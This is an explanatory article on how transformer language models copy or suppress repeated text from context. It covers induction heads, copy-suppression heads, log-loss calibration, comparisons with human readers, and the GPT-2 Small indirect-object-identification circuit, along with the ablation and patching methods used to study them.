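# When language models should copy repeated material and when they should suppress copying

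## Copying from context and the parts of a model that do it

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text given everything written so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Names and phrases often recur in a text, and documents quote their own earlier pages, so a model can predict a piece of text because that piece, or the passage it belongs to, already appears in the prompt or in the text generated so far. This is called context copying. It is often right, but it can also be badly wrong, and in those cases the model does better to suppress the repeated continuation.

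If a user asks a model to repeat exactly the sentence "The ferry leaves the north pier at six and the south pier at nine," every word of the answer is in the prompt, in order, and any departure is a mistake. In an unfinished list such as "Paris, Rome, Madrid, Lisbon,", the model should repeat the commas but not the cities. The proverb that begins "All's fair in love and" continues with "war", but "love" would also fit the grammar and appears two words back, so a model that relies too heavily on its context will produce "love" instead.

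### From text to probabilities

Models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each position in the text, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities: p(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s), where z_t is the logit of token t and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Raising the logit of "war" by 1 while the others stay fixed multiplies its odds by about 2.7.

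Most current language models are transformers, and later work on copying builds on the description of them in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each position in the text has its own vector, the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token at that position. Every layer reads this vector, computes something, and adds the result to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an "unembedding" matrix to get the logits. Because the layers add their results, researchers can ask how much a given component raised or lowered a given token's logit.

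MLP layers and attention layers do the adding. Each attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel and move information between positions. MLP layers work on each position separately, so anything a model copies from earlier in the text has to travel through attention heads.

An attention head has two parts. The QK part (for "query" and "key") determines how much the head attends to each earlier position. It compares a query vector from the current position i with a key vector from each earlier position j, and a softmax over those comparisons yields attention weights A_ij that sum to 1. The OV part ("output" and "value") determines what the head adds to the residual stream given those weights. The head adds Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j to position i, where x_j is the residual stream at position j and W_O W_V is a fixed matrix learned in training. The two parts use different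 parameters, so researchers can study them separately. This separation matters for copying because two heads can attend to the same earlier token, and one can raise that token's logit while the other lowers it.

### Copying with a single head, and its limits

The simplest copying needs only one attention head. Elhage and colleagues trained a transformer with a single attention layer and no MLPs, and judged 10 of its 12 heads to be copying heads. They based this on the eigenvalues of each head's OV matrix, which maps input tokens to output logits. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination. They cautioned that the test shows copying only on average, because a matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive can still lower the logits of particular tokens.

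Heads like these attend back to tokens that could plausibly come next and raise their logits. They don't track how the text used those tokens before, which leads to odd errors. A head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This sort of copying can easily cause an error in the proverb, since "love" is the kind of word that follows "and".

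### The induction circuit

Two attention layers let a model use a better rule for copying. In a text of the form A B … A, where the current token is the second A, the model can find the earlier A and predict the token that followed it. A single head cannot do this. It would have to attend to B *because A precedes it*, but in the first layer B's position holds information about B only.

The circuit gets round this with two heads in different layers:

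1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and copies what it finds there. The position of B now holds two pieces of information, that its own token is B and that the token before it was A.
2. In a later layer, the induction head forms its query from the current token, A, and its keys from the information about preceding tokens. The query and key match at the position of B, so the head's attention goes there.
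3. The head's OV part copies B into the current position, which raises the logit of B.

If there is no earlier A, the induction head attends to the first token of the text and does nearly nothing. In the proverb, "And" has not occurred before, so a strict induction head has nothing to match, and any tendency to predict "love" must come from something else. In the list of cities, the circuit is harmful when the current token is a comma. The earlier commas preceded "Rome", "Madrid" and "Lisbon", so the rule promotes cities that the list already contains.

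In the ferry sentence, when the copy reaches "pier at", the earlier text offers two continuations, "six" and "nine". Matching on "at", or even "pier at", cannot choose between them, so the match has to reach back to "north" or "south". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) allows for this by defining induction heads as matching "current and/or recent tokens". In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, reported a test of how well simple rules describe these heads. In two-layer models, his group replaced the attention of the relevant heads with idealised rules and measured how much of the damage from removing each head the rule undid. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, exact A B … A matching recovered about 65%, and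 a rule that also matched on two tokens in a row added another 10%, leaving about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained.

There is good evidence beyond attention patterns that the circuit is real. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to give the label that followed an item earlier in the prompt, and read the mechanism off the weights. The first layer attends to the previous position, the second uses what the first retrieved to direct its attention, and the output layer returns what the second found. In a simplified version of the model, they could describe all of training with 19 numbers, of which only three grew large, one for each of those steps. Other constructions also exist. Olsson and colleagues saw signs in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, of one in which an earlier head finds the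 previous copy of the current token and passes on its *position*, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a large commercial model from Anthropic, also copies in two steps, but it matches partly on meaning. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave it the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it completes with "Sally". They split the attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, which are directions in the residual stream that they could label with a meaning. One set of heads carried "Aunt" forward to the position of "Sally", as previous-token heads should. The heads that then fetched "Sally" combined a search for names of any kind with a search for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers turned down the feature for "name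 of an aunt or uncle" as those heads read it, Haiku stopped answering "Sally" and offered generic aunt names. Kamath and colleagues warn that even this account is heavily simplified.

### How researchers find induction heads

In the standard test for heads that copy from context, researchers draw a sequence of random tokens, repeat it, and record where each head attends during the repeat. They use random tokens because in ordinary text a head might attend to the right word merely because that word is likely in English. Nothing in a model's training makes one random token likely to follow another, so the model can use only the repetition to predict the next token.

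Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, test each attention head for induction on sequences of 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. For each token in the second half, they take the attention the head places on the token that came right after its earlier copy. They add up these weights, average over 1,000 random sequences and normalise to get an induction score between 0 and 1. A perfect induction head scores 1, while a head that spread its attention evenly over everything before it would score about 0.01. Real heads fall along the whole range, so any cutoff for calling a head an induction head is a convention. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that about 3% of heads in Meta's Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or more on a similar measure and that some reach 0.98.

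Such a score covers only half of the original definition. Olsson and colleagues require both prefix matching, which means attending to the token that followed the earlier copy, and copying, which means raising that token's logit. Later work often drops the copying requirement. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) explains why, citing an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which a model's total capacity to copy fell almost linearly as they pruned heads, starting with the weakest copiers. If nearly every head copies a little, a copying score does not distinguish induction heads from the rest.

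Scoring heads by their attention is sensible for finding those that match patterns, but it doesn't show whether they copy. An anti-induction head attends to the same place as an induction head but lowers the logit of the token there, so it can score just as well. Scores that measure copying directly also need careful interpretation. Olsson and colleagues describe a head in a 13-billion-parameter model that scores 0.85 for prefix matching and only 0.20 for copying, on a scale from −1 to 1. The head helps to translate between English, French and German. It seems to move something closer to a word's meaning than to the token itself, much like the concept induction heads that researchers have since identified.

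### Three ways of looking inside

Scores from random tokens are descriptive. To learn what a component contributes on a real prompt, researchers rely mainly on three techniques.

The **logit lens** applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as though processing stopped there. Elhage and colleagues credit it to Nostalgebraist, a user of the forum LessWrong. On the proverb, it might show "love" as the top prediction halfway through the model and "war" at the end. That would locate the change between two layers, but it would not identify the component responsible or prove that later layers used the intermediate prediction. Elhage and colleagues also found that the unembedding interacts mostly with a small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, so the lens can miss information held in the others.

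**Ablation** removes a component's contribution and measures what changes. The crude version replaces the component's output with zeros, which can put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. Yin and Steinhardt therefore prefer mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output. If an ablation does damage, that is causal evidence that the intact model relied on the component for the measure being used, but the result can differ on another measure. Olsson and colleagues compared the model's error at the 500th token of a text with its error at the 50th, and found that induction heads accounted for almost all of the improvement in small models without MLPs. They ran no ablations on their large models. Yin and Steinhardt tested 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters on a different measure, accuracy on a task after ten worked examples in the prompt. Removing induction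 heads reduced accuracy, but many of those heads also behaved somewhat like function vector heads, which carry a compact encoding of the task. When the researchers spared the strongest function vector heads, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters did about as much harm as removing random ones. So the initial loss of accuracy, which seemed to show that induction heads perform these tasks, came largely from their overlap with function vector heads. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, in the same experiments, induction heads still mattered more than function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap shrank with size.

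A null result is even weaker evidence, because other heads can compensate. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes two heads in GPT-2 Small that lower the logits of tokens that earlier layers predict and that already appear in the context. When the earlier head is removed, the later one often compensates, because the token it would suppress is still strongly predicted at that point. Kamath and colleagues saw the same effect in Haiku, where they needed to alter fewer than half as many heads to get the same result when they froze the attention of all the others.

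**Activation patching** replaces an internal activation with the one from another prompt. For example, one could run a model on the Aunt Sally text and again with "Mary" in place of "Sally", then insert a single head's output from the Sally run into the Mary run. If the prediction moves towards "Sally", that output carried the name. Yin and Steinhardt use a variant to find function vector heads. They average a head's output over prompts with correct worked examples, insert the average into prompts with shuffled answers, and measure how much this restores the right answer. Unlike ablation, which shows only whether a component matters, patching shows what information it carries, but only information that differs between the chosen prompts. Swapping Sally for Mary can show how the name travels but not how the model determines that a name should come next, since both prompts call for one. A successful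 patch also does not rule out other routes by which the same information could arrive.

### Copying from the context and reciting from memory

A model can also reproduce text from its training data that appears nowhere in its prompt, which is a different ability from copying from context. Muşat and colleagues distinguish in-context learning, where the model picks up an association from its input, from in-weights learning, where training has stored the association in the model's parameters. Reciting memorised passages, which raises questions of copyright and privacy, is a case of in-weights learning and a separate subject.

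Copying from context and recalling from training can produce the same output. Given "to be or not to", a model may produce "be" because "be" followed the first "to", because it has seen the line thousands of times, or for both reasons, and the output alone doesn't show which. Random tokens remove this ambiguity because the model has no memorized continuation to recall. In the proverb "all's fair in love and war", the two processes lead to different final words, since "war" can come only from training and "love" can be copied from the context.

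### Two meanings of "should"

Whether a model should copy can be judged by how well it predicts text or by whether it obeys the user. In training, the penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Over many texts, this penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. If one list in fifty like the one above went on to name Rome again, the right probability for "Rome" would be 2%, not 0%. Judged by obedience, the model should copy when a user asks for a sentence back word for word, and should avoid repeats when a user asks for ten different cities, however common repeats may be in lists that people write.

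By the standard of prediction, a good rule can still fail on a given token. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the stretch of training in which induction heads form. Afterwards the model was much better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. It was worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before, even though its average error fell during that stretch. The model had been given no instructions, so the standard of obedience does not apply.

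The two standards often agree. When someone in a transcript asks for a quotation and gets it, the quotation is also the most likely continuation. The standards conflict when the request is unusual. If a user wants an exact copy of a sentence that contains the misspelling "recieve", the model should reproduce the misspelling, but a model that relies on the ordinary statistics of English would tend to correct it.

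## When repetition is the right prediction: text statistics, ideal predictors and human readers

If prediction is the only goal, the probability a model gives to repeating a word should match how often writers repeat it. That probability varies greatly from word to word and depends on how well the earlier text predicts what comes next.

### Why words come in bursts

Church (2000), in *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation*, found that names repeat within Associated Press news stories far more often than they would if each word were drawn independently. The name of the Panamanian general Manuel Noriega had a probability p of about 0.006 of appearing in a story. Under independence, the probability of two appearances would be p², or 0.000036. The actual figure was about three-quarters of p, or 0.0045, which is 125 times higher.

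Church cut each story in half and asked how often a word in the first half turned up again in the second. In 1990, 1,143 stories had "hostages" in their first half, and 56% of those had it in their second half too. Among the stories whose first half lacked the word, 0.7% had it in the second. Other words from the same year differ widely:

| Word | Share of all stories with the word in the second half | Share when the first half also has it | Ratio (rounded) |
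|---|---|---|---|
| Aristide | 0.0006 | 0.90 | 1,500 |
| Noriega | 0.0079 | 0.71 | 90 |
| hostages | 0.015 | 0.56 | 37 |
| Kennedy | 0.012 | 0.27 | 23 |
| except | 0.016 | 0.049 | 3 |
| John | 0.068 | 0.18 | 3 |

"Kennedy" and "except" are about equally common, but one mention of "Kennedy" raises the chance of a repeat far more than one mention of "except" does. Rare surnames and topic words readily recur once they have appeared, while an earlier mention hardly changes the chance of seeing a function word or an ordinary first name again.

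To see why, let r be the chance that half a document contains the word, and let r vary between documents because their subjects differ. If the two halves are independent once the subject is fixed, the chance of finding the word in the second half, given that it is in the first, is E[r²]/E[r] = E[r] + Var(r)/E[r]. The first mention is evidence about the subject, and Var(r)/E[r] is how much that evidence raises the chance of a second mention. Suppose one story in a hundred concerns Panama, each half of such a story names Noriega four times in five, and other stories never name him. The chance for a random story is 0.008, and after one mention it is 0.8, close to what Church measured. With half as many Panama stories, the first number would halve and the second would stay the same. This fits Church's more surprising result, that the chance of a second mention hardly depends on how common the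 word is. "Except" appears at much the same rate whatever the subject, so its variance is small and one occurrence barely raises the chance of another.

These are the chances that a word appears anywhere in half a document, but a language model must estimate the much smaller chance that the word comes next. Engineers working on speech recognition had already built models to do this. Kuhn (1988), in *Speech Recognition and the Frequency of Recently Used Words*, combined two estimates of each word's probability, one from a large training corpus and one from a "cache" of the last 200 words of the same part of speech. With a weight of 0.2 on the cache, the probability of the nouns that actually occurred rose by an average factor of 2.3. With a weight of 0.9, it fell by a factor of 1.5, so giving recent words too much weight was worse than ignoring them.

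Kuhn expected content words to benefit more from a cache than function words, but prepositions gained by up to 7.5 times. The paper's conclusion states the reverse, contradicting its own figures. Kuhn suggested that a cache estimates the frequencies of prepositions reliably because there are so few of them. If so, the gain comes partly from better estimation, and Church's comparison of document halves is more direct evidence on burstiness. Clarkson and Robinson, in *Language Model Adaptation Using Mixtures and an Exponentially Decaying Cache*, refined the cache by making a word's chance of recurring decay exponentially over time. Neural pointer models later kept the mixture but used the network to compute, for each word, how much weight to put on copying and which earlier word to copy.

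### The best probability for a copied token

Kuhn's overweighted cache illustrates a general rule about log loss, the training penalty of −log p. Take all the contexts that a model cannot tell apart, and let q be the share of them in which the copied token really does come next. If the model gives that token probability p, its expected loss is

L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

The model also has to divide the remaining probability among the other tokens, which adds a term that does not depend on p. The slope of L is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), which is negative below q, positive above it and zero at p = q. L is therefore lowest when the copied token's probability equals its conditional frequency, q.

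Suppose the copied token is right half the time and the model gives it a probability of 0.8. The expected loss is −0.5 ln 0.8 − 0.5 ln 0.2 = 0.916 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.5 it would be ln 2 = 0.693 nats, so overconfidence adds 0.223 nats. Lowering the token's logit by ln 4, about 1.39, reduces its odds from 4 to 1 to even and removes this excess loss, without changing the relative odds of the other tokens. Lowering the logit by another ln 4 would reduce the token's probability to 0.2 and bring the loss back to 0.916 nats, so in this example too much suppression increases the loss as much as too much copying.

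Training pushes the model toward this correction. The slope of the expected loss with respect to the copied token's *logit* is p − q, so gradient descent lowers the logit when the model copies too confidently and raises it when the model copies too little. The main evidence about which component makes the correction comes from ablations of the copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 Small.

A model whose probabilities match the frequencies in this way is calibrated, but calibration alone is a weak standard. If half of those contexts are names, which repeat 90% of the time, and half are list items, which repeat 10% of the time, a model that always predicts a 50% chance of repetition is calibrated and has a loss of 0.693 nats per token. A model that can tell names from list items, and predicts 90% and 10%, is also calibrated but has a loss of only 0.325. Uniform suppression can correct average overconfidence,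 but to get the larger gain the model has to recognise which kind of repetition is present.

### What an ideal predictor does with a short history

Nobody knows the true conditional frequencies in natural text, so researchers use artificial sequences for which they can calculate the best possible prediction. A Markov chain of order k is a random sequence in which each token depends only on the previous k tokens. If every prompt comes from a new chain, the model has to estimate that chain's probabilities from the prompt.

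Predicting the next token by counting what followed earlier occurrences of the last k tokens gives overconfident probabilities. An induction head with perfectly sharp attention predicts this way. If those k tokens have occurred only once before, counting gives the token that followed them a probability of 1 and every other token 0, so the loss is infinite if any other token comes next.

How much less confident the model should be depends on how the chains were generated. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) analyses one setting in which every set of next-token probabilities is equally likely in advance, and each context has its own independent set. The ideal predictor then adds 1 to the count of each possible next token before dividing by the total. Repetition is informative in this setting, but a single earlier match justifies only modest confidence.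 With five possible tokens, the token that followed that match gets (1 + 1)/(1 + 5), or 33%. If there are three earlier matches and all agree, the repeated token gets 50%, and if there are ten and all agree, it gets 73%.

D'Angelo and colleagues prove that a two-layer induction circuit can make this sort of correction in two ways. Its attention can be soft, so that partial matches count as well. In the simplest version, each earlier position s gets the weight w_s = exp(β × number of matching tokens), and the prediction for token m is

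p(m) = (c/|V| + Σ w_s over positions where m came next) / (c + Σ w_s over all positions),

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. When β is very large, only the best matches count. At smaller values the circuit blends long matches with short ones.

In the ferry sentence, when the copy has reached "north pier at", the place before "six" matches on three words and the place before "nine" on two. With β = 2, treating words as tokens and ignoring all other positions, "six" gets 88% and "nine" 12%. A larger β would move "six" closer to 100%. An older statistical technique, Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, also blends estimates from contexts of different lengths, but its mixing weights are fixed in advance. In the induction circuit, the mix shifts towards shorter contexts when long matches are scarce. The circuit also accepts matches with gaps, which the older technique does not.

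The other correction is the constant c, which comes from a special token at the start of the text. Attention to this token adds the same small amount to every possible continuation, as if each had already appeared a fraction of a time. An induction head attends to the first token when it finds no match, and in this analysis that token also acts as a prior that weakens the effect of the matches the head does find.

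The researchers then trained small transformers on order-two chains with five tokens. The trained models came close to the ideal predictor by spreading their attention over partial matches when there was no start token, and by using the start token when there was one. In a harder setting, contexts that ended in the same token tended to have similar continuations, so a short match gave evidence about what would follow a longer one. The models then combined evidence from matches of different lengths even when a start token was available, and they beat every version of the simple adding rule. They also gave more weight to agreement on the most recent token than on the one before it. Finding the ideal weights for this setting is still an open problem, and a five-token vocabulary is much simpler than English. Still, partial matching may explain some of the effect that exact A B … A matching failed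 to explain in Scherlis's test.

An ideal predictor sometimes relies on what it learned in training rather than on the prompt, as with the proverb about love and war. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains and varied the number of chains. Such a model can estimate from the current sequence how often each state follows each other state, or it can identify which training chain produced the sequence and recall that chain's probabilities. Recall needs a shorter sequence to predict well, but it fails on a chain the model has never met. Models trained on few chains ended up using recall, while those trained on many abruptly formed an induction head and estimated from the sequence. At intermediate numbers of chains, models formed the induction head but later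 switched to recall.

### Choosing which earlier position to copy

So far the rule for finding the relevant part of the text has stayed fixed. In real text, the useful precedent may be the previous word in one passage and the corresponding item of the previous line in another. *Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) studies this problem with a task in which each next token depends on a single earlier token, one, two or three places before it. This distance, called the lag, is constant within a sequence but varies between sequences, and the model isn't told what it is. The probabilities that link the two tokens are the same in every sequence, so the model can learn them in training and needs the prompt only to find the lag.

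The ideal predictor considers every possible lag, weights each by how well it explains the sequence so far, and averages their predictions. As the sequence grows, nearly all the weight settles on one lag. D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion show by construction how three attention layers can approximate this:

1. The first layer looks at each token and scores the candidate lags by how likely that token would be if each lag were the true one.
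2. The second layer gathers these scores from the whole sequence.
3. The third layer attends to the earlier token at the lag with the best average score and copies it into the current position, where the output layer turns it into a prediction of what usually follows that token.

The third layer is the selective induction head. An ordinary induction head looks for a matching token, whereas this one picks a position based on which rule has predicted the text well so far. Trained three-layer models performed as well as the construction and showed similar attention patterns. Two-layer attention-only models could not solve the task. The scores are a shortcut and differ from the true likelihoods. The researchers proved only for simpler cases that the shortcut favours the right lag, and relied on experiments for the rest.

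Something similar happens in a real language model, although the evidence is thinner. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) examined five induction heads in one layer of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-1.5B. They repeated a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times, so that each word had several earlier continuations the heads could attend to. One head attended mostly to the latest repetition, another to the first, and a third to all of them about equally. When they scrambled the words of the third repetition, making it useless for predicting the next word, two heads almost stopped attending to it.

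Saanum and Schulz then made three scrambled versions of the phrase, A, B and C, and showed the model each one three times in mixed order. Every word now had different continuations in different versions, so only an earlier copy of the same version reliably predicted the next word. Most of the heads attended more to these matching copies. One head spread its attention evenly during the first three blocks and then settled on the matching version, which Saanum and Schulz interpret as learning within the prompt, perhaps driven by prediction errors. A simpler possibility is that the head compares several preceding tokens, which would lead it to attend more to matching blocks once they existed. In an order such as A, B, A, C, only the third block has an earlier match. The study also measured only attention, on a single phrase, so it doesn't show how much these heads changed the model's predictions.

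### People and GPT-2 on repeated passages

Human readers provide another standard for judging a model's predictions, because people also predict upcoming words and notice when a text repeats. *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (Vaidya, Turek and Huth, 2023) compared people with GPT-2 Small, which the researchers had adjusted to read whole words. They took five passages, most of them about 50 to 65 words long, from transcripts of spoken stories and showed each passage two to four times in a row. A hundred participants saw the words one at a time, for 400 milliseconds each. About every 13 words, the display stopped and showed the last ten words, and participants had ten seconds to type the next one. If they got it wrong, they saw the right answer before going on. They knew that the text would repeat, but not where.

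On the first presentation, people and GPT-2 were about equally accurate, and the same words were easy for both. For one passage, the correlation between human and model accuracy was 0.87 on the first presentation, 0.24 on the second and 0.05 on the third. People improved modestly each time, while GPT-2 was nearly perfect after a single presentation. The gap in accuracy is more informative than the drop in correlation, because a model that gets almost everything right has little variation in accuracy to correlate with.

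The researchers traced GPT-2's advantage to induction-like attention, which appears sharply in the sixth of its twelve layers and continues to the last. They then tried to make the model more forgetful by adding a distance-dependent bias to the attention scores of every head in one layer. The bias followed a power law, as the decay of human memory tends to. They tuned it to human answers on one passage and tested it on the other four. Applying it in layer 6 raised the model's correlation with people by about 0.2 on later presentations and lowered it by about 0.03 on the first. The bias helped whichever layer they applied it to, including layers before the induction pattern appears. Either other mechanisms also help the model remember earlier text, or changes in early layers disrupt the input that induction heads need.

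The bias made the model more humanlike but worse at prediction. On ordinary stories without repeated passages, it raised perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) by more than 40% when applied in layer 6 and by about 15% in layer 9, which the researchers considered the best compromise. They infer that part of GPT-2's general skill comes from its superhuman recall. That is plausible, but some of the increase may come from altering a finished model without retraining the rest of it.

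Models newer than GPT-2 have not become more like people in how they predict text. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) reviews studies of reading times, which are shorter for words that readers find predictable. Up to a point, models that predict text better also predict reading times better. Past that point, better models predict reading times worse, because they correctly predict words that surprise most readers. Oh and Linzen attribute this to two kinds of memory. Models retain far more of their training data than people retain of what they have read, and they keep every earlier word of the current text available without decay. A model can therefore predict the return of a minor character whom the reader of a long Russian novel has forgotten. When people reread a passage, they speed up less than they would if they remembered it word for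 word.

Oh and Linzen review several studies in which models fit reading times better when they had weaker access to earlier words, but at least one study found the opposite, and they call the evidence preliminary. They also regard superhuman prediction as a defect only in a model of human readers. If a passage does repeat word for word, giving its next word a probability near 1 is correct under log loss, even if few people could do the same. Human performance therefore shows how readers use repetition, but it doesn't limit how much a model should copy.

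Neither human readers' predictions nor log loss determines how a model should respond to an instruction. Suppose people who retype a 200-word passage get each word right 99% of the time. A perfectly calibrated model of their typing would give each correct word a probability of 0.99, and sampling from those probabilities would reproduce the whole passage correctly only about 13% of the time. A user who asks for an exact copy wants all 200 words right. Always choosing the most likely word would avoid the errors, but that is a decision about how to generate text, separate from the model's predictions.

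## Intervention studies of sentences with a repeated name

The sentence "When John and Mary went to the store ..." should end with "John". Both names appear in the context and fit the grammar, so a model has to copy one and suppress the other. Researchers call this task indirect object identification, after the grammatical role of the missing name. The model has no instruction to follow, so the correct answer is the more likely next word, which is "John" because writers seldom describe Mary giving milk to Mary.

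In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out much of how GPT-2 Small does this. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and used both orders of the first two names. Their main measure was the logit difference, z_John − z_Mary in the example. Across 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the repeated one, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences. The right name's average probability was only 49%, because the sentence can also continue with words such as "the" or "her". The logit difference compares only the two names, so it can't detect a component that makes both more likely by the same factor.

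### How GPT-2 Small avoids the repeated name

A simple algorithm solves the task: list the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads, out of the model's 144, that roughly does this. Three groups carry out the main steps:

1. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "Mary". They attend to the first "Mary" and write its position into the residual stream.
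2. Inhibition heads act at the last word, "to". They attend to the second "Mary", pick up the information stored there, and alter the queries of the name-moving heads so that those heads attend less to "Mary".
3. Name-moving heads, also at "to", attend to the earlier names and copy what they find. On average, 59% of their attention falls on the right name.

The induction circuit helps with the first step. Using information from previous-token heads, induction heads at the second "Mary" attend to "went". This would ordinarily promote "went" as the next word, but here the inhibition heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "Mary". Wang and colleagues did not establish how the pointer works.

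In this chain, the model suppresses "Mary" by directing attention away from it before copying happens, rather than by copying it and then lowering its logit.

Wang and colleagues traced the chain backwards from the output with path patching, which is activation patching restricted to one route. They took a head's output from a matching sentence with three different names, inserted it only into the input of a chosen later component, and measured how much the logit difference fell. They also checked that the name-moving heads copy names in general. When they passed a name's encoding through one of these heads, the same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

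The inhibition heads could be marking the word "Mary" or the place where it first stood. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from sentences that changed one and kept the other. The results roughly fit

logit difference ≈ 2.31 s_pos + 0.99 s_tok,

where each s is 1 for the original signal and −1 for a reversed one, and s_tok is 0 when the signal concerns an unrelated name. With the right position and an unrelated name, the logit difference was still 2.45. With the right name and the reversed position it fell to −0.99, so the model preferred "Mary". GPT-2 Small therefore mostly avoids a place in the text, and only secondarily a word.

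### What happens when heads are removed

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside it. They took the averages from sentences with three different names, which contain no trace of the repetition. The circuit alone kept 87% of the model's logit difference. They then removed groups of heads from the isolated circuit, which starts from a logit difference of roughly 3:

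| Heads removed from the isolated circuit | Remaining logit difference |
|---|---|
| Four inhibition heads | 0.24 |
| Three duplicate-token heads | 0.60 |
| Four induction heads | 0.97 |
| Two previous-token heads | 1.31 |
| Two negative heads | 4.07 |

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name-moving heads from the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads began to copy the right name and the negative heads lowered its logit less.

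The circuit is also incomplete. A search for damaging combinations of heads found sets whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by up to 3.09 in logit difference. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers running throughout and did not explain what those layers do. Removing every MLP layer except the first made the model prefer the repeated name.

The last row of the table covers two negative heads, which attend to "John" much as the name-moving heads do, but lower its logit. Removing them improves performance on the task, so it is odd that training produced them. Wang and colleagues guessed that they "hedge", reducing the model's confidence to avoid a large loss when it is wrong. This is consistent with log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, but these sentences can't test it because the name the heads oppose is always the right answer. *Copy Suppression*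 later explained the same two heads using ordinary text.

### When both names occur twice

The simple algorithm treats the person whose name has occurred twice as the giver. This fails in "When John and Mary went to the store, John was happy. Mary gave a drink to", where both names occur twice. The right answer is still "John", but discarding every repeated name leaves nothing to output.

Wang and colleagues tested the full model on sentences of this kind. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. In a control, the extra sentence was about Mary, so her name occurred three times and John's once. The model then preferred the wrong name only 0.4% of the time, so the extra length did not cause the errors. This is good evidence that the model relies on detecting duplicates, although it does far better than the algorithm would.

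Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also ran the isolated circuit on such sentences and added a version in which "John" occurs three times. They expected the algorithm to suppress the most frequent name in that version and answer "Mary". This expectation goes beyond the rule Wang and colleagues stated, which would again discard both names, but the algorithm fails under either interpretation.

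| Sentence | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "Mary" repeated | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| "John" twice, "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "John" three times, "Mary" twice | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The numbers are average logit differences over 200 sentences of each type. The full model gets worse as "John" recurs but still favours that name. At a logit difference of 2.12, "John" gets 89% of the two names' combined probability. Nainani and colleagues describe this as choosing "John" about 89% of the time, but an average logit difference doesn't show how many sentences the model gets right.

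More strangely, the original circuit outperforms the model it is supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation procedure and called it "S2 Hacking", where S2 is the second mention of the subject. In the original sentences only "Mary" repeats, so the circuit includes the connections from the second "Mary" into the duplicate-token heads and omits those from other words. When researchers isolate the circuit, they replace the omitted connections with averages. On the new sentences, this removes the information that "John" also occurs twice. The isolated circuit can then detect only Mary's repetition, which in effect gives it the answer.

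In the full model, one inhibition head splits its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary", while others strongly favour "Mary". This would explain why the model is less sure but still usually right. Nainani and colleagues restored ten connections from the second "John", which brought the circuit's logit difference down to 77% of the model's. For the sentences with three mentions of "John", they restored twenty. They needed no new heads. Starting from the old circuit made them more likely to reuse its heads, but a separate search for name-moving and inhibition heads found the same ones.

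It is still unclear how the model selects which repeated name to inhibit. The model does better when "John" comes first, and Nainani and colleagues suggest that a previous-token head determines the selection, because it attends mostly to whichever name came first. But previous-token heads help to flag a name as repeated, so if that head flagged "John" more strongly when "John" came first, the model should do worse on those sentences rather than better.

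### Mistakes and changes of wording

The circuit is incomplete even on the original type of sentence. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, collected the 884 sentences out of 100,000 on which GPT-2 Small ranked the wrong name higher. Under mean ablation, the circuit matched 99.5% of the model's right choices but only 15% of its mistakes. This failure barely affects the average logit difference because the model's mistakes are so rare.

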